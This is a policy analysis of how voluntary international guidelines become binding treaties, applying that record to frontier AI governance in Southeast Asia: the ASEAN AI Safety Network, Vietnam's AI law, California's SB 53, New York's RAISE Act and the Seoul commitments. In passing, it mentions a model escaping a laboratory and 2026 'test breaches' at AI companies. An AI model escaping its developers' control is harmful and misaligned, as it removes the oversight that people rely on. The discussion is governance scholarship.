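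Reciprocal economic gains have the best record of leading to binding rules. Convention 108 kept data moving between its members, ASEAN's digital agreement gives each member's companies easier access to other markets, and the EU wanted to avoid 27 different sets of AI rules. All three cases led to binding texts, and none of the texts that stayed voluntary offered comparable gains. Such gains are not necessary, since countries also adopted treaties on displacement and environmental rights. They do not guarantee enforcement either. Companies wanted open data flows, but RCEP's members excluded its electronic commerce chapter from the dispute procedure.

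Shared measurement allowed governments to write precise duties. Europe's monitoring of sulphur made a 30 per cent cut easy to check, and IAEA inspections did the same for a ban on nuclear weapons. But Northeast Asian governments monitor acid rain together without a treaty, and ASEAN's members have not adopted a limit on burning despite satellite monitoring.

A chair can set a date for signing, but it cannot make a burdensome duty attractive to governments. As ASEAN's chair in 2026, the Philippines wanted to finish both the digital economy agreement and the South China Sea code, but only the agreement was ready by the November summit. Both had the same chair, so the difference must lie mainly in what governments would gain and lose. Similarly, Malaysia's representative on ASEAN's human rights commission wanted binding conventions, but got declarations and a work plan.

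Courts did little to turn voluntary texts into treaties, but they did much of the enforcing afterwards. The American Declaration is the exception, because the Inter-American Court gave it legal effect without a treaty of its own. Guzman and Meyer's explanation for such cases is that governments wanting closer cooperation can set up a tribunal whose opinions shape what all governments expect a treaty to mean, even those that would never have agreed to the same duty in negotiations. This effect has limits, since the United States still rejects the Court's reading. Governments that accept a court may also already be more willing to comply, so courts probably deserve less credit than a simple comparison suggests.

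Outside pressure worked when the outsider could withhold something valuable. Britain passed a data protection law largely because its firms feared losing access to foreign data, and a poor American grade on human trafficking put a country's aid at risk. Indonesia's neighbours could make no comparable threat, and Australian money for ASEAN's human rights commission helped produce only declarations. Powerful states can also influence others by joining a treaty themselves. The statistical model in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* suggests that US ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 changed Russia's chance of ratifying it and Brazil's chance of joining the treaty against landmines.

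Pressure can also come from inside a country. Raustiala (2008), in *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, discusses the idea that campaigners want "real" treaties and governments supply them. Soft law would then mostly cover technical subjects that few campaigners follow. ASEAN's cyber norms fit this idea, but its environmental declaration does not, because campaigners took part in the drafting and still lost the binding text. Raustiala is also cautious about the idea because it assumes that campaigners overrate treaties.

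The burden on the state that has to change fits more of the cases than any single trigger does. Governments readily accepted binding duties they already met, and held back when the duties would have constrained China's ships, Indonesia's plantations or employers of migrant workers. This explanation becomes circular if a refusal is taken as evidence that the burden was heavy, so the burden has to be judged from evidence that predates the treaty, such as existing national law or earlier treaty commitments. The trafficking convention passes this test, since nine of ASEAN's ten members at the time had already ratified the UN protocol. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because it placed costly new duties on companies even though three large governments wanted something weaker for general-purpose models. Those three could not block the law by themselves, whereas any ASEAN member could have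 blocked a treaty.

### What the statistics show

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, of whether treaties achieve their aims. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team searched eleven databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. Only about 82 gave enough detail to pool, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

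The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). They then compared six policy areas: trade and finance, security, maritime issues, human rights, the environment and humanitarian crises.

Treaties on trade and finance were the only ones that consistently achieved their aims, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. In the other five areas, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, did better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because reaching consensus among many governments weakens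 the text.

These results mostly agree with Downs and colleagues on enforcement and count against scholars who expect monitoring to work. They also match the table in that economic gains had the best record there too. But the table records whether governments made a text binding, while Hoffman's team asked whether binding texts worked.

Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none. This is the most awkward result for the idea of hardening. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may change governments' behaviour, through contact and shared norms, more than the later legal steps do. If so, the long wait for ratification matters less than lawyers assume. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already begun to change, as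 appears to have happened with sulphur in Europe, so some of the effect measured from signing may be a trend that was already under way.

The z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a small effect in a very large dataset can have a higher score than a large effect in a small one. Trade researchers often have records for thousands of pairs of countries over decades, while a study of a regional human rights treaty may have a few dozen countries. Some of the advantage of trade treaties could therefore reflect more data. That would not explain why some treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including increases in child labour, but this may be because repressive governments joined it for diplomatic credit when conditions were already getting worse.

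The evidence on enforcement has a similar problem, because governments choose whether to put sanctions in a treaty, and those that accept them may be the ones that already intend to comply. Adding sanctions to the haze treaty might only have kept Indonesia out for longer. Under the study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, "naming and shaming" was also to count as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties. ASEAN's members could probably manage some naming and shaming, but not fines, so a finding about enforcement in general would be a poor guide to which kind would work for them.

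The summary's title also overstates its evidence. The team analysed 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or have not been rigorously studied. It is safer to conclude that researchers have seldom been able to detect benefits from treaties outside trade and finance, and that signing one is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

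### Guidelines that nobody followed up

Researchers usually study a guideline because it had some effect, and the table has the same bias. All seven of its cases from outside ASEAN led to a binding text, so they can't show how often guidelines harden in Africa, the Americas or Europe. Four of the eight ASEAN cases led to a binding text.

Even a rate of one in two is probably far too high for ASEAN as a whole. Abdul Aziz and Dehousse counted roughly 300 instruments among members alone, of which 141 were legally binding and about 160 were political texts. Many of those political texts never had an advocate or press coverage. Estimating how often ASEAN's guidelines harden would require tracking all 160, including the forgotten work plans.

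Some studies do find that guidelines had little effect. The World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. For *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, researchers interviewed officials and other informants in four high-income countries four years after the code's adoption, and most reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of it. An earlier study, eleven months after adoption, had found much the same. The extra time made little difference, though four years is short compared with the ten-year median in the table.

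A voluntary text can also look like a failure for a long time before it hardens. The 1971 neutrality declaration produced no treaty until the nuclear ban in 1995, 24 years later. The South China Sea declaration is now 24 years old, the one on migrant workers is 19 and the human rights declaration is 14. Judging by their records so far, treaties look unlikely but can't be ruled out.

Fifteen cases are enough to disprove simple rules. Escazú disproves the claim that governments need trade gains to accept a treaty, and ASEAN's response to ransomware disproves the claim that damaging attacks are enough to make guidelines binding. But the cases cannot show how much each trigger contributes, because eight possible triggers, each present or absent, give 256 combinations. The cases are also not independent, since eight of them share ASEAN's consensus rule. At most, they support the claim that a voluntary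 text is more likely to become binding when the states that matter already do most of what it recommends, or when they can gain something by joining. The evidence that binding texts then change behaviour is much weaker, especially where no court or regulator can penalise violations.

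## What the record implies for frontier AI

None of the companies that build the most capable AI models is based in Southeast Asia. ASEAN's members use those models and could be harmed if they fail, but have little say in how American and Chinese companies build them. Their joint texts on AI are voluntary, except for the clause in the digital economy agreement, which probably requires only cooperation.

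### ASEAN's guides, roadmap and safety network

In February 2024 the digital ministers of ASEAN endorsed a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* for organisations that develop or use "traditional" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or predicts whether a borrower will repay. The guide has seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability. It recommends that organisations set up a governing body such as an ethics board, assess the risks of each system, test it for bias, and tell people when they are dealing with AI. It also recommends involving a person more closely in a system's decisions when the risk is higher.

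The Guide is voluntary and does not replace national law. It draws on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which also had seven requirements, many of them similar. The EU passed a law five years later, while ASEAN has no plan for one, so the wording of the original guidelines explains little of the difference.

The Guide did not cover generative AI, which produces text and images, although ChatGPT had been public for more than a year by then. Ministers filled that gap in January 2025 with a supplement whose topics include testing, incident reporting and research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). ASEAN also adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which Secretary-General Kao described as a source of practical tools for members (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). In the *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), ministers widened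 the remit of their working group on AI to include safety, laws, regulations and standards, so ASEAN already has a group that could draft common rules.

On 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is voluntary and non-binding. It will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. None of the functions CADE lists would let it inspect a model or demand information from a developer.

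The leaders left the network's operating rules and funding to their ministers. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) describes the network as one of Malaysia's priorities as ASEAN's chair. The US-ASEAN Business Council expected Malaysia's formal proposal in January (*ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). That month the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The ministers made the network a "supporting mechanism" under the working group in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026).

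The network's start date has slipped. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, Kao (2025) looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026, but in July 2026 Kao promised it "within this year". The delay is short compared with the haze centre's, but the network may need a sponsor, as ASEAN's regional cyber response team did.

Safety also competes with other goals. The economic section of the chair's statement from the leaders' May summit (ASEAN, 2026) welcomed a hub to help small firms use AI and the region's first shared supercomputer, but did not mention the network. The supercomputer performs 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, it would take about 75 years to reach the 10²⁵ training operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training uses less precise arithmetic, which runs much faster on the same chips, but a run of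 that size would probably still take years.

### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. It follows the EU in setting stricter duties for riskier systems, as Kashyap (2026) explains in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Two days before the law took effect, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium, but Vietnam went ahead on schedule.

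The law also applies to foreign companies. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must keep a contact point in Vietnam and, if the system needs certification before use, must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. These requirements could spare Vietnam a problem Singapore had with its haze law, when officials struggled for years to serve documents on companies abroad.

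Kashyap would put much of the responsibility on the banks and hospitals that use AI, because a regulator can always find them. Singapore's financial regulator already does something similar. In 2024 it published voluntary good practices for managing AI. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but it can inspect the bank and subject it to closer scrutiny. Guidance is much stronger when the body that issues it also licenses those who receive it, a power the ASEAN Secretariat does not have.

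Other members are moving more slowly. Malaysia's digital minister told parliament in October that an AI bill would arrive early in 2027, and Indonesia's two presidential regulations on AI were awaiting signature in September. If several members pass different laws, companies may start asking for a common text, as they did over data protection in Europe. But these laws mostly address bad decisions about individuals, such as unfairly refusing someone a loan. They are less suited to risks such as a model escaping from a laboratory in California, which could cause harm without any local business using it.

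### The case for and against a binding ASEAN text

In Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, Kyle Dane Ballogan argues that ASEAN needs binding rules on AI because the risks cross borders and members differ widely in their ability to manage them. Ballogan names Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste as the least prepared. Common rules would act as a safety net for them and give all members more collective leverage.

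The point about leverage is the best of these. A developer might ignore the rules of one small market, but would find it harder to ignore those of eleven governments with almost 700 million people between them. Ballogan's precedent is weaker. The essay cites the haze treaty as a case of members accepting obligations and sanctions, but that treaty has no sanctions, and Indonesia took twelve years to join it.

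Uneven capacity also counts against a general treaty, as it did in cybersecurity. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, members would probably agree only to duties that all of them could already meet. An ASEAN treaty would also bind governments that host almost none of the developers whose conduct matters most.

There is little sign that ASEAN members want binding regional rules on AI. In January 2024 the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives promised that the country would present ASEAN with a regulatory framework for AI in 2026. In 2026 the Philippines was instead preparing a leaders' declaration on AI for small businesses. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, plans to promote wider use of AI and easier data flows (Baharudin 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

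### The voluntary layer above ASEAN

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the Gulf signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which have no means of enforcement. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so.

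The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six governments, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

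The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) accepted that frontier models are a cross-border problem and agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. But the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers were not among them, just as the nuclear powers have not joined the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-free zone.

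Governments have also begun to talk about a treaty. On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Five days later Vivian Balakrishnan, who introduced Singapore's haze bill in 2014 and is now its foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that it was too late to ask for a pause. He wanted governments to consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards instead. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also suggested an international institution for technical standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example.

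On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Of the cases compared earlier, only sulphur came close to that pace, and there European governments already had a numerical target, a monitoring system and a treaty to which they could attach the target.

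### One company pledge becomes law

Two American states have turned part of the Seoul commitments into legal duties, including a duty to publish a safety framework. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

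| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework? | Companies that chose to sign | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above US$500 million | Largely the same developers |
| What about risk thresholds? | Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk | Similar |
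| What if a model crosses one? | Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards are not enough | Follow the published framework; no general ban | Follow the published framework; no general ban |
| Can the company change its framework? | Yes | Yes, but it must publish major changes and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, with similar publication duties |
| Who can act on a breach? | Nobody | The state's attorney general, through the courts | The state's attorney general, through the courts |
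| What is the maximum penalty? | None | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |

The duty became binding and enforceable in court, but the strictest promise was left out. Under SB 53, a company must keep any promise to stop that it writes into its framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague. The company can also rewrite the framework if it explains why. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments later removed it.

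The penalties are also small. For the smallest company that SB 53 covers, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent. The duty is easy to meet, since the leading developers were already publishing frameworks when California passed the law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that binding texts often require what the parties would do anyway. SB 53 is still useful because it protects employees who report dangers and stops a company from quietly abandoning its framework. It also applies to risks from models that a company uses only internally, which lawyers think the EU's AI Act may not cover.

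### Which triggers exist for frontier AI

A region with few frontier developers can be harmed by decisions made elsewhere, as Singapore has been by haze from neighboring countries. Its governments could easily promise one another not to build dangerous AI, just as ASEAN's members renounced nuclear weapons, but the promise would change nothing in California or Beijing. *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance* (Phar and Li, 2026) describes the region's worry that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would manage crises between the superpowers and leave Southeast Asia exposed to the damage.

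Unlike nuclear powers, which do not sell warheads to Southeast Asian customers, AI companies want to sell their models there, so governments can set conditions for entry. They have no similar leverage over a model that a company never releases.

Some measurement exists for frontier AI. Lawmakers can set a clear threshold based on the number of operations used to train a model, but companies report that number themselves, whereas European governments could check one another's sulphur emissions figures. The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU AI Office's power to test models, which ASEAN's network lacks.

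Frontier AI also had a shock, though not a disaster, when the OpenAI and Anthropic test breaches became public in the summer of 2026. Within four months, governments produced several declarations, much as ASEAN responded to the 1997 fires with a voluntary plan.

Whether states can expect reciprocal gains depends on the duty. Common rules on documents and incident reports would save companies the cost of following eleven sets of rules, and a similar saving helped ASEAN agree on digital trade. The United States and China might each accept a limit on developing dangerous models if the other did, but each might also prefer to stay ahead, and ASEAN has nothing comparable to offer them in return.

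Regional bodies could now draw on several existing texts for rules on frontier AI. The Seoul commitments, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice contain similar duties to assess risks and publish frameworks, and most leading developers have accepted at least one of them. ASEAN's members have borrowed from a global text before, when they copied the UN's definition of trafficking.

Liability under a neighbour's law is the most developed trigger. The EU can already fine foreign developers that offer models in its market, and Vietnam's law covers foreign providers of high-risk systems. Singapore's haze Act shows that such a law can go years without a fine when the evidence is abroad. A government writing an AI law can include from the start the investigative powers that Singapore added only in 2026.

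### How the timing compares

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. The growth over a period of y years is therefore:

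growth = 2^(12y ÷ 3.6)

One year contains 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold increase. The table applies this rate to the eleven cases that led to a binding text, counting calendar years from the first voluntary text.

| Case | Years to a binding text | Doublings | Years to entry into force | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur (Europe) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| AI (EU) | 5 | 17 | 5 | 17 |
| Cybersecurity (Africa) | 5 | 17 | 14 | 47 |
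| Environmental rights (Latin America) | 6 | 20 | 9 | 30 |
| Data protection (Europe) | 8 | 27 | 12 | 40 |
| Digital trade (ASEAN) | 10 | 33 | 11 (expected) | 37 |
| Displacement (Africa) | 11 | 37 | 14 | 47 |
| Haze (ASEAN) | 12 | 40 | 13 | 43 |
| Trafficking (ASEAN) | 18 | 60 | 20 | 67 |
| Human rights (Americas) | 21 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Nuclear weapons (ASEAN) | 24 | 80 | 26 | 87 |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. Forty doublings would multiply the time horizon by about a trillion, which is meaningless as the length of a task, so only the fastest rows are useful. Public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Sulphur took the equivalent of ten doublings to reach a protocol in force, and ten doublings would turn 27 hours into about 27,600 hours, or fourteen years of full-time work.

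The pace could slow. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and its growth to 27 hours over the next twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, although METR now uses harder tasks. If the doubling time lengthened to 7.2 months, the time horizon would still double five times in sulphur's three years, a 32-fold increase. A longer time horizon does not translate directly into more danger, because it measures only what a model can do, and danger also depends on what people let it do.

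Recent AI texts have moved faster than most of the older cases. SB 53 became law sixteen months after the Seoul commitments, the same interval that separated the Ottawa pledge on sulphur from the Helsinki Protocol. But even the nine months between ASEAN's declaration on its safety network and Kao's renewed promise to establish it were long enough for more than two doublings.

Governments will be slow to change an agreed text, and a list of dangerous capabilities could be out of date before the last country ratifies it. Duties to report incidents, give inspectors access or review the rules every year would stay useful for much longer. Governments can also avoid part of the wait for ratification by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it.

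### The options

Incident reporting is the best place to begin. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's deadline is 72 hours. A Southeast Asian government could require any developer that sells a covered model there to send it the same report. This would add very little work for developers, which matters a lot because success in the earlier cases was closely associated with low burden. ASEAN's network could then circulate the reports.

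A company can still hide an incident, so the rules should penalise late reports and protect employees who come forward. ASEAN's governments should also avoid repeating a clause from their haze centre agreement that lets a government block the release of information it has supplied.

**Market-access rules** could come next, through national law. Members could agree on a few common conditions for selling the most capable models, such as a local representative and a published safety framework, and let each national regulator enforce them. No treaty would be needed, so members that were ready could start without the others. These rules would do little about models that anyone can download, since there may be no seller to bar from the market.

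Trade clauses have the best record of becoming binding. Groups of willing members could use the phased entry in ASEAN's digital economy agreement to share incident reports. But trade agreements mainly exist to remove barriers, and a safety rule can be a barrier. The most urgent step is to make sure that the agreement's clause on source code does not stop a regulator from inspecting a model.

Singapore's haze Act suggests a fourth option, in which a country holds developers liable for harm within its borders, wherever they trained the model. Courts could use presumptions, as that Act does, for example by presuming fault if a developer fails to keep proper records. Liability would work best against companies with offices or customers in the region. It would be much less useful after a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owned. The EU dropped its own proposal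 on AI liability in 2025.

A framework treaty with later protocols, as Balakrishnan suggested, belongs at the UN rather than in ASEAN, because it needs the states that host the developers. Such treaties have a mixed record. Europe's air pollution convention began with shared monitoring and gained binding cuts within six years, but the haze treaty still has no protocols. Negotiators could improve the odds of agreeing on protocols if the first text set up a technical body to test models and left limits on risk for later.

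These options can run together, but their order matters. Reporting and market-access rules need only national laws, while a global treaty would take years even if the United States and China wanted it. If a treaty followed, those laws would provide some of its wording and a record of what had worked.

### Objections

Binding rules adopted early could lock in the wrong duties. If ASEAN members had made the 2024 Guide binding, they would have spent years ratifying a text that left out generative AI. The first draft of the EU's AI Act also had no rules for general-purpose models. An outdated law can also do harm, because companies' safety staff may spend time on paperwork for risks that no longer matter.

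The usual reply is to bind governments and companies to procedures and keep the technical details in annexes that are easier to change. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, for instance, can tighten existing limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote, without new ratifications. This answers much of the objection for a global treaty, but ASEAN decides by consensus, so one member could keep an outdated annex in place. ASEAN's members therefore have good reason to put detailed duties in national law and keep any regional treaty short. But rules that are easy to update can also be easy to loosen, as the EU's changes to the AI Act showed.

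Strict rules in small markets could also lead developers to sell elsewhere first, leaving Southeast Asian hospitals and businesses with older tools. The risk is greatest for ASEAN members such as Laos, where developers would lose little revenue by staying out. But most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code when they could have left Europe, and the companies that objected to Vietnam's law asked for more time. Developers would have even less reason to stay away if the rules matched duties they already meet in California.

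Washington and Beijing are largely the only governments that can restrain frontier developers when companies keep their models to themselves. The American states that passed the first laws on frontier AI control neither foreign policy nor the national market, but they still obtained duties that cover internal use because the developers were within reach of their courts. Southeast Asian governments lack that reach. Their laws can govern what developers sell and report in the region, but the decision to train a dangerous model would remain with the company and the government that hosts it.
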